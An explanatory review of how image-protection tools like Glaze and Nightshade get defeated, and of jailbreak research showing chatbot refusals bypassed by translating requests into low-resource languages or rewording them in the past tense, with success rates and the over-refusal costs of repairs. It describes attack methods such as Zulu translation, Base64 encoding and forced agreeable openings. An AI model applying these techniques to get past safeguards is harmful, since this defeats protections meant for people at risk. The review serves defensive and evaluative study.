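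Hönig and colleagues asked the Glaze team for their fine-tuning script and found that it differed slightly from the public one. It used different software and settings, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the version 2.1 named in the Glaze paper. When they ran both scripts on one artist's protected pictures, the protection held against the Glaze team's script but weakened considerably against the public one. The Glaze team's script also imitated unprotected art clearly worse than the public one did, so some of the apparent protection may have come from the script itself.

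The script may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also measured success differently. Shan and colleagues asked artists whether an imitation succeeded, while Hönig and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two imitations.

Shan and colleagues had tried many other variations, including giving the copier a different encoder, leaving three quarters of an artist's work unprotected, and sending protected pictures to a commercial copying service. The artists' ratings of the protection stayed above 87% throughout. But an artist can't control which script or settings a copier uses, so a protection has to work with all the common ones.

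### Why protectors are at a disadvantage

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) had already described a deeper problem with such tools. The paper studied Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times, and a similar tool, LowKey. Both worked well against an ordinary facial-recognition model, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

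A company that collects photographs from the web can get around these tools in two ways. It can run the public tool on photographs of other people and train its model to treat the altered and original versions alike. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the error rate for protected people fell to that of the average person. The company can also wait for better models, which takes no skill or knowledge of the tool. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in the model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, a model published a month earlier.

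Once someone has copied a picture, its owner can't change the protection on that copy. The protection has to work against every model built later, while a new model only has to cope with protections already in use. The developer of a broken image classifier, by contrast, can replace it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that there would be no arms race between the two sides, because a company can always apply a newer model to old pictures. Updating the tool did not help much either. When half of a person's photographs had the original Fawkes protection and half had the new one, the model that Fawkes 1.0 had completely fooled made errors only 6% of the time. A single unprotected photograph could also weaken the protection significantly.

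Shan and colleagues argued that protecting art differs from protecting faces. A facial-recognition model outputs a single name, so it often still identifies the right person when the protection is weakened. A generated picture can be slightly wrong, and even a small error in style may make it useless. When they tested Glaze against Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' retraining method, artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. Styles also change faster than faces. More than 81% of the artists they surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about theft of their old styles.

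These differences are real, but they do not solve the problem of old pictures, and noisy upscaling worked without retraining the encoder. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a future method might break Glaze and expose art it had previously protected.

### The toolmakers' replies

Hönig and colleagues based IMPRESS++ on an earlier removal method, IMPRESS. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) criticized its use of an automated measure that checks whether a model called CLIP assigns the imitation to the right genre. This measure can count a useless imitation as a success, because even a very bad cubist painting is recognizably cubist. The team had used a CLIP measure alongside artists' ratings in the original Glaze paper, but dropped it in October 2023. They also found that IMPRESS worked less well on living artists than on famous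 historical ones, whose styles the image generator had already learned.

Hönig and colleagues addressed both points by using human judges and including living artists. Noisy upscaling did about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). However, the judges were not artists, and Shan and colleagues doubted that crowd workers know enough about art to judge imitations. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. But most people who buy art are not artists either, so the opinions of non-artists matter for an artist's income.

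In its reply to the study, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 to resist it better. The team said the method often damages faces, textures and high-contrast art. They later added that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images than their own first attempt. In a small test by Hönig and colleagues, crowd workers had no clear preference between original artworks and noisily upscaled versions.

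The two groups disagree most about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The Glaze team compared its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. Hönig and colleagues worried that artists who trust such a tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The tools also slightly degrade the art.

The extra work a tool creates for a copier can be partly measured. In Hönig and colleagues' experiments, noisy upscaling took about 217 seconds per picture, or 65 minutes for an artist's 18 pictures, and the fine-tuning took another 40 minutes. The upscaling therefore more than doubled the computing time, which might deter a casual copier but not a determined one. The protection can also deter people who don't know that a removal method exists. Keeping the tool's code secret helps less. According to the Glaze website,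 the team keeps the code private "to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", but the ordinary fine-tuning script and noisy upscaling both worked without access to the code.

### Removing newer protections

*Nightshade* (2023) describes a second tool from the Glaze team, which alters a picture of one thing so that it looks to the model like something else. The tool is meant to discourage companies from collecting images without permission, since enough altered pictures could damage their models. If a company detects the altered pictures and discards them, they aren't used for training, which is what the owner wanted.

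That last argument fails if the company can clean the pictures instead. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a model on clean and altered versions of the same images to recognize and remove the alterations. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the changes differ from image to image but always come from the same process. LightShed isn't a naive attack, because building such a remover takes expertise, but running a finished one could take very little expertise.

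Using Glaze and Nightshade together may not help. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that their changes are consistently detectable, and easier to detect when both tools are used. Removal methods have also been updated to target newer versions of Glaze, and *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a removal model trained on pictures protected with Glaze 2.1. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines how image protections break when the copier uses a different model from the one the protection was designed for, a weakness much like the one the ordinary script exposed in Glaze.

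In July 2026, the Glaze website warned artists that the tool was not a permanent solution. It still said that cropping, compressing or adding noise to a picture would not break the protection, and it listed only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks.

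## Refusal training and translated requests (2023 to 2026)

Translating a harmful request could get it past a chatbot's refusal training, much as ordinary image processing often defeated artwork-protection tools whose makers had not planned for it. In 2023, GPT-4 refused nearly every harmful request on a standard English list, but it answered about half of them after researchers used Google Translate to put them into Zulu. By 2026, translation alone rarely worked on the big companies' models in the languages researchers test most, though it still worked in some others.

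### What refusal training covers

A chatbot first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text in many languages and formats, a stage called pretraining. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. People or another AI system judge its answers to harmful requests, and the training makes refusals more likely. This refusal training uses far less varied data than pretraining, and most work on it has focused on English.

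Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. One, which they call competing objectives, is that the model has learned to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the attacker can tell the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. That instruction looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal hardly ever follows such an opening. On 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, this worked on GPT-4 22% of the time, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting.

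The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining is broader than refusal training, so the model gains abilities that refusal training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. The more capable model was therefore less safe against this attack, and they argued that more data and larger models would not fix the problem by themselves. They listed translation as another example of mismatched generalization.

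They could not see the companies' training data, so their evidence for both explanations was indirect. But one result shows how narrow refusal training can be. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their 28 attacks worked.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated all 520 requests in their version of AdvBench into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then classified the answers as harmful, refused or unclear. The table shows some of the results in percent, with three English-based jailbreaks for comparison.

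| Request | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 55.77 | 43.64 | 0.59 |
| Instructions that rule out refusals | 11.92 | 87.50 | 0.58 |
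| Base64 | 0.19 | 99.62 | 0.19 |

The last four languages are "low-resource", meaning little text exists for training models on them. At least one of the four worked on 79% of requests, which became the paper's best-known figure. The attacker gets four tries at each request under this measure. If the four languages had succeeded independently, the figure would have been 84%, so their successes overlapped only a little more than chance would produce.

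Yong and colleagues compared the 79% success rate with 56% for the role-play jailbreak and a reported 47% for GCG on an older version of GPT-4. Zulu alone, with one try per request, is a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the role-play jailbreak. Someone had to write that jailbreak, while the translation cost two cents per 1,000 characters. However, the role-play answers were more detailed, and the study counted an answer as harmful if it engaged with the request, even if it wasn't useful.

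The Base64 row can be compared with earlier tests of GPT-4 by Wei and colleagues, who succeeded with 34% of encoded requests, though they used different requests and also asked for the answers in Base64. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had since added protection against known jailbreaks of this kind. If so, OpenAI had blocked an encoding trick but left GPT-4 nearly unguarded against machine-translated requests.

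In the same month, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released MultiJail, a dataset that later researchers have used heavily, with their paper *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It has 315 harmful English requests, most of them from Anthropic's collection of attempts to misuse a chatbot, and native speakers translated each one into nine other languages. Deng and colleagues called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They used Google Translate to put the answers into English and GPT-4 to judge them.

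Plain translation worked much less often on MultiJail than in Yong and colleagues' tests. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English requests and an average of 10.19% in the other languages. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95% and 5.96%. The choice of languages seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies. Both tested GPT-4 in Bengali and got nearly the same rate, about 13%, but MultiJail has no Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try all nine languages succeeded on 44.76% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 27.30% with GPT-4.

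Deng and colleagues also put a well-known English role-play jailbreak before the translated requests. GPT-3.5's average rose to 80.92%, but the jailbreak had already reached 72.06% with English requests, so translation added fairly little. When they translated the jailbreak as well, the average fell to 58.66%, perhaps because GPT-3.5 could no longer follow its long instructions. For the plain requests, machine translation gave about the same result as human translation (11.15% compared with 10.19%), so an attacker did not need to know the language.

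### What had changed by 2026

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the test on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They machine-translated the MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 had an attack success rate above 10%, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski concluded that translating a request is no longer enough to get past the safeguards.

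Marx and Dunaiski contrasted their results with the 83.49% rate of unsafe answers that Deng and colleagues had reported for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023. That comparison is misleading because the older figure is for requests with the English role-play jailbreak attached. With translation alone, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 7.94% of the Swahili requests, a lower rate than DeepSeek's three years later. The Zulu results are better evidence of progress, since GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of requests in 2023 and none of the seven newer models exceeded 17.4%.

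The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the two studies used different requests and one of them was small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests whose translations scored well on three automatic measures, so DeepSeek's 17.4% is about eight requests. The models tested were also well behind the best available in May 2026.

Attacks spread over several turns succeeded much more often. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 scripts in each language, all taken from conversations in which people had already jailbroken a model. In English, between 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 83.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of the scripts produced harmful answers. The rates were usually lower in the African languages, so the weakness was in how the models handled long conversations, not in the language. Because every script had already worked once, these rates do not measure how often a new attacker would succeed.

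A larger study supports the finding that plain translation has become much less effective as an attack. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran all of MultiJail ten times on each of 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, producing 1.9 million answers. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and several versions of Grok 4. Across the ten languages, the share of unsafe answers was between 2.3% and 6.6% for every Claude, GPT and DeepSeek configuration. It reached 11.8% for Gemini and 28.1% for Grok.

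English was the most dangerous language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali, but found incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers across languages. They have no explanation for the reversal. These results mean testers can't assume that a model is safest in English.

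Translating harmful requests still gets them past some models, especially in languages outside the usual lists. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 55% in Yoruba, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Each language had only 14 requests, so a single answer moves the rate by seven points, but one or two odd answers can't explain a drop from 90% to 35%.

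In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found even larger gaps in Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model. It failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

Ivanova's measurements of the model's internals fit mismatched generalization. Earlier researchers had found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a request. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The activations for harmful and harmless requests were fairly distinct in English but nearly overlapped in Bashkir and Tajik, so the model had little internal signal to base a refusal on in those two languages. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to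 the activations, non-refusals fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian but only from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

### When a bad translation looks like safety

A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses or because it does not understand the request. In Hmong, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of requests, but attacks succeeded only 29% of the time because two thirds of its answers were unclear. It often just identified the language or translated the request back into English. Success rates alone would therefore make GPT-4 look safer in Hmong than in Zulu.

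Deng and colleagues had the same difficulty with Llama 2, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.27% of the Bengali requests but gave irrelevant or unnatural answers to 40.63%. With a better translation, or a later model that reads Bengali well, those requests could get harmful answers even if the refusal training stayed the same.

When a test counts refusals, a nonsense answer can be scored as compliance. Ivanova's figures include every answer that is not a refusal. For Belarusian, about 24% of answers were not refusals, while a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%. The 92% for Tajik may therefore overstate how much usable help the model gave.

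Marx and Dunaiski tried to measure the effect of translation quality by having native speakers correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves. In their results table, success rose by about 12 percentage points in both isiXhosa and isiZulu, although they report gains of 28.6% and 30.6% in their conclusion. They inferred that poor translation had made the attacks less successful. But success also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. The human testers could adapt to each answer, unlike a fixed script, and that could account for the whole gain. The testers' individual success rates also varied widely, from 29% to 79% in isiZulu.

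Zhang and colleagues separated the possible causes with a statistical model that psychologists use for exams. The models are the test-takers, and giving a safe answer counts as getting the question right. The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α_i is how sharply request i separates safe models from unsafe ones. θ_j is model j's general safety, and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe the model is in language L. β_i is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, γ_L is the extra difficulty of language L across all requests, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty specific to this request in that language. All the terms with an L are zero for English.

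Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. This need not contradict Marx and Dunaiski, who used machine translations into other languages, whereas native speakers translated MultiJail. The effect was concentrated in a few bad translations. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali reread 945 of the translated requests and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. The 50 requests with the most extreme τ included six severe mistranslations, one of which turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up.

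Such mistakes made the models look less safe, presumably because the judge penalized them for answering harmless questions. Garbled text can therefore bias a safety score in either direction. The English originals also have flaws. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate MultiJail's 315 requests, it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless, including one about preventing credit-card fraud.

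The judge may also be less accurate in some languages. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with human raters on all 50 sampled answers in Korean but on only 70% of those in Swahili. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids free-text answers for a similar reason. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed alternatives, so the model doesn't have to write grammatical text in a language it handles poorly. This method measures the model's preference, but not whether an attacker would get anything useful.

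### Guard models in other languages

Many developers screen a chatbot's requests or answers with a separate classifier, called a guard model. Guard models have the same weakness when their training is mostly in English. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two guard models on harmful requests in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. LlamaGuard detected 59% of the English requests and 50% of the multilingual ones, while OpenAI's moderation tool detected 60% and 29%. When the multilingual requests also contained jailbreaks, LlamaGuard detected 41% and OpenAI's tool detected 22%.

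*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes such drops to a decision boundary that was "never exercised" in the other languages, rather than to an inability to reason in them. The guard model may understand the text well enough, but it has not been trained to tell harmful text from harmless text in those languages. If so, a moderate amount of training in more languages should repair much of the damage.

The results mostly bear this out. Shan, Yang and colleagues started from a language model that already knew Southeast Asian languages and trained a small add-on to make it a guard model. Its F1 score rose from 26% to 98%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful requests that the guard model flags:

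F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They measured this on their own benchmark, so it may not hold for requests from other sources. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a less striking but more even result for a guard model trained in English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score on users' requests was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the Indian languages.

A developer may not need training data in every language. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained a guard model on 13 languages spread across the groups. The larger version's average scores on 11 low-resource languages outside those 13 ranged from 82.6 to 86.3, compared with 86.3 in English. In a separate test, a model trained only on Hindi did about as well in Sindhi as one trained on Sindhi.

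Another option is to translate everything into English before screening it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies, including one that found this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. But it depends on a good translator, and a harmful request would get through if it were mistranslated as a harmless one.

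### What multilingual refusal training repairs

Developers can also extend refusal training to more languages. Deng and colleagues wrote 50 English examples, about a third of them harmful requests with suitable refusals, and had GPT-3.5 translate them into the nine other MultiJail languages. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the resulting 500 examples cut unsafe answers to plain translated requests from 10.19% to 3.95%. With the role-play jailbreak attached, the rate fell only from 80.92% to 60.00%. The multilingual training reduced failures from competing objectives proportionally far less than failures from mismatched generalization.

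Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in the training data. As it rose from zero to 100%, safe answers rose from 60% to 91%, but accuracy on ordinary reasoning questions fell from 47% to 35%. They suspected that the refusals were too brief and uniform. Nobody would train a model on refusals alone, but even a 30% share lowered accuracy by about five points and raised safety by only four.

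Because they trained and tested in the same ten languages, this experiment can't show whether the repair works in others. Their results for SeaLLM-v2, a model with additional training in several Southeast Asian languages, suggest it may not. SeaLLM-v2 gave unsafe answers to 2.86% of requests in Vietnamese and 4.44% in Thai, which its training covered, but to 26.03% in Bengali and 30.48% in Swahili. These results are less encouraging than Bansal and Mishra's with guard models. A classifier only has to sort text into two groups, an ability that may transfer between languages more easily than a habit of refusing.

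Extra training can also make models less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which open models learned refusals by imitating one of OpenAI's models. Jailbreak success rates rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the imitated answers were ambiguous half-refusals. Filtering these out reduced the damage. In another study, teaching a model a new language with harmless examples weakened its refusals.

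Most of these tests use requests translated from English, so they can show whether a defense recognizes the same request in Hausa, but not whether it recognizes harms that an English speaker would never have thought to include. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, warns that English-centered evaluations overstate the protection guard models offer. Bansal and Mishra's larger guard model, which had done so well on translated requests, scored only 56.8 on a naturally collected set with labels that reflect local norms. Their smaller version scored 69.4. DuoGuard had the highest score on that set, 76.6, although it had the lowest average on the English tests of all the guard models they compared.

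## Refusal training and reworded requests (2024 to 2026)

An attacker can also leave a harmful request in English and change only its grammar. In 2024, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 88 of 100 requests put into the past tense, and a model trained to resist GCG did even worse. Developers can train models to resist this, but the training usually makes them refuse many more harmless requests. Some companies' newer models resist rewording far better than 2024 models did, but other companies' models were still easy to fool in late 2025.

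### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive model, to turn each one into a question about the past. They sent each target model up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. They deliberately left out known tricks that would have helped, such as telling the model how to begin its answer.

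Three judges graded the answers: GPT-4, Llama-3 70B, and a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, first as originally written and then in the past tense. The last column shows the GPT-4 judge's result for 20 rewordings in the future tense.

| Model | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 70B judge | Rule | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0 → 27 | 0 → 9 | 7 → 32 | 11 |
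| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 → 53 | 0 → 25 | 8 → 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 → 74 | 0 → 47 | 5 → 73 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 → 74 | 0 → 51 | 3 → 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6 → 82 | 5 → 41 | 13 → 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 → 83 | 1 → 66 | 34 → 80 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 88 | 1 → 65 | 13 → 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 → 98 | 21 → 56 | 34 → 79 | 94 |
| o1-mini | 3 → 84 | 3 → 50 | 6 → 77 | 45 |
| o1-preview | 2 → 78 | 2 → 50 | 8 → 82 | 56 |

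R2D2, the model trained against GCG, gave harmful answers to reworded requests at the highest rate of any model, according to the GPT-4 judge. It also gave harmful answers to 23% of the direct requests, far more than any other model, so its refusals were weak even without rewording. The experiment shows that the model remained vulnerable to reworded requests after GCG training. It did not include the same model without that training, so it cannot show whether the training helped a little, did nothing or made things worse.

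Llama-3 8B did best, but it was also the only model that ran with an additional instruction telling it to avoid harmful answers.

The future-tense results help separate the effect of the past tense from the effect of rewording a request 20 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 53% of requests in the past tense but 5% in the future tense, so the past tense itself mattered for that model, though it hardly mattered for R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that harmful requests about the future may be more common in refusal training than those about the past, or that models treat questions about history as harmless.

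They also wondered why refusal training would carry over to other languages, as some studies had found, but not to another tense. They guessed that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. The claim about languages is doubtful as a general rule, because models have answered many harmful requests in Zulu, Bashkir and Tajik.

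### Rewording compared with GCG

GCG strings for the same 100 requests already existed, computed on an open model called Vicuna. Andriushchenko and Flammarion sent these to two OpenAI models and used the Llama-3 70B judge for both attacks:

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings computed on Vicuna | 47% | 1% |
| Past-tense rewording | 47% | 65% |

GCG and rewording worked equally well on the older model. On the newer one, GCG hardly worked, while rewording worked even better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that newer models can be patched against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

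OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so this is only one possible explanation. GPT-4o may differ more from Vicuna than GPT-3.5 Turbo does, so the strings would transfer badly even without a patch. Strings computed on GPT-4o itself might have done better, but outsiders can't see the gradients needed to compute them. Either way, a tester who had only rerun the best-known attack of 2023 would have thought GPT-4o almost immune.

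The first rewording alone worked on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, according to the GPT-4 judge, so the extra tries don't explain the gap on that model. With 100 rewordings per request, the attack succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests, matching an earlier, more elaborate attack. But repeating AdvBench requests 100 times without rewording them can also produce a high success rate on some models, which makes the 100% figure less impressive.

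### The requests that survived twenty tries

If every request had a 57% chance of success on every try, three tries would succeed on 92% of requests. Twenty tries would succeed on practically all of them:

1 − (1 − 0.57)^20 ≈ 0.99999995

On GPT-4o, 12 of the 100 requests failed on all twenty tries, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain requests. If those 12 could never work and the other 88 each worked 65% of the time, the success rate would match the observed 57% on the first try and 88% after twenty. The real chances probably varied more, because success rates often kept rising until about the tenth try, whereas in this simple version they would level off after four or five.

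A tester who tried only one rewording per request would have missed about a third of the requests that eventually worked.

For most models, the attack nearly always worked on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because these requests contain words that make the harm obvious in any tense. It also did worse on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. This is partly because the attack asks how people once did something, and the resulting explanation is useful to someone who wants instructions but doesn't provide the poem.

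### How much harmful help the models gave

The size of the effect varied widely by judge. Figures ranged from 56% to 98% for R2D2 and from 25% to 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The refusal-phrase rule was unreliable even on direct requests, where it classified 34% of GPT-4o mini's answers as harmful, compared with 1% for the other two judges. But the figures rose for every model under all three judges, and the smallest increase was from 0% to 9%.

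The results for o1-mini and o1-preview are harder to interpret. These models reason at length before answering, and OpenAI had trained them to consider its usage policies while reasoning. Many of their supposedly harmful answers, such as general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself, were of little use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion often found notes in the summaries of the models' reasoning that a request might be harmful, but the models then answered because the request was about history. They concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common.

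OpenAI also screened requests to the o1 models with a filter, which blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The filter therefore had much the same weakness as the models.

### What the repair costs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal. They tested it on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, they mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, and they measured it on JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests.

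| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Past-tense success, Llama-3 70B judge | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74% | 47% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The 5% mix stopped the attack completely according to both judges, but the model refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests, up from 3. The 2% mix was a better compromise in some ways. Its over-refusal rate was well below Llama-3 8B's 19%, and the attack worked on it slightly less often.

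Every mix had the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 in the 2% mix to only about 900 in the 30% mix. A developer with more ordinary data might therefore see fewer refusals of harmless requests, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected. However, the harmless test requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test may have missed the people most likely to be wrongly refused after this repair, such as a history student asking how a past crime was committed.

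The repair worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. But the test used the same kind of rewording as the training, so it doesn't show whether the repair extends to other kinds, such as requests written as poems or translated into another language.

In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) repeated the repair on four small open models and found it less reliable. They also tested their own new method and two defenses, circuit breakers and RepBend, that alter a model's internal representations of harmful content. Each cell in the table shows the past-tense success rate followed by the over-refusal rate, both in percent. Their harmless requests were different and harder, so these over-refusal rates are not comparable with those for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

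| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 / 28.9 | 51 / 12.9 | 38 / 70.5 | 28 / 43.5 |
| 5% past-tense refusals | 21 / 50.8 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 89.0 | 21 / 57.9 |
| 30% past-tense refusals | 3 / 80.3 | 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 94.9 | 8 / 91.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 / 84.8 | 47 / 13.1 | 36 / 71.1 | 20 / 43.1 |
| RepBend | 11 / 77.9 | 30 / 12.2 | 27 / 84.7 | 23 / 42.8 |
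| ASGuard | 8 / 66.8 | 8 / 70.5 | 19 / 88.0 | 9 / 69.2 |

The 5% mix eliminated the attack only on Gemma, but it also cut that model's score on a general knowledge test from 72.2 to 43.1. On Qwen, it tripled over-refusal and barely affected the attack. The 30% mix made Qwen refuse nearly every harmless request in the test.

ASGuard first looks for the cause of the weakness inside the model. Park and colleagues compared requests that the model answered only when they were reworded in the past tense with requests that it refused in either tense. They looked for attention heads, the components that move information between words, that mattered only in the first group. Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points. Some of the heads seem to respond to tense, since a simple classifier using the activity of a single head could tell past from present with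 up to 77% accuracy.

Next, they trained a set of multipliers that adjust the output of these heads so that the model refuses. They fine-tuned the model on refusals with the multipliers in place, then removed them. This was meant to teach the model a way of refusing that doesn't depend on the faulty heads.

This cut the attack's success rate to between 8% and 19% without reducing general knowledge. Over-refusal rose on all four models, by 17.5 to 57.6 percentage points, although Park and colleagues describe the method as minimizing it. They also seem to have used the same list of 100 requests to find the heads and to test the result, which may make the method look better than it is.

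Some evidence suggests that this repair also works against attacks that don't use the past tense. On the repaired Llama model, GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak's, which rewrites requests in formal logic, fell from 30% to 15%. However, the repaired model also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests, so it would probably have refused more requests of any kind. These results don't show whether the model became better at recognizing harm or more reluctant to answer in general.

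A repair doesn't always raise over-refusal. RepBend cut the attack's success on Qwen from 51% to 30% while over-refusal fell slightly, although the model also refused somewhat fewer openly toxic requests. But safer models usually refuse more requests of every kind. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 models by Cui and colleagues, in which the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.89. A developer who patches one kind of rewording after another could end up with a model that is safe mainly because it refuses too much.

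Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested checking the model's answers instead. There are countless ways to ask for something harmful, but the answers should be easier to recognize.

### Other rewordings and newer models

The past tense is one of many ways to reword a request. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) looked for ordinary questions related to a harmful request that the model refused. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some of these questions, even though nobody had written them as jailbreaks. The search was not naive, because it used a second model without safety training, but anyone could have typed the resulting questions.

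None of the later studies described here repeated the original past-tense experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest is OpenAI's 2025 test of Anthropic's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Claude models were particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance*, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better, but mistakes by the automatic grader had made Claude look weaker than it was.

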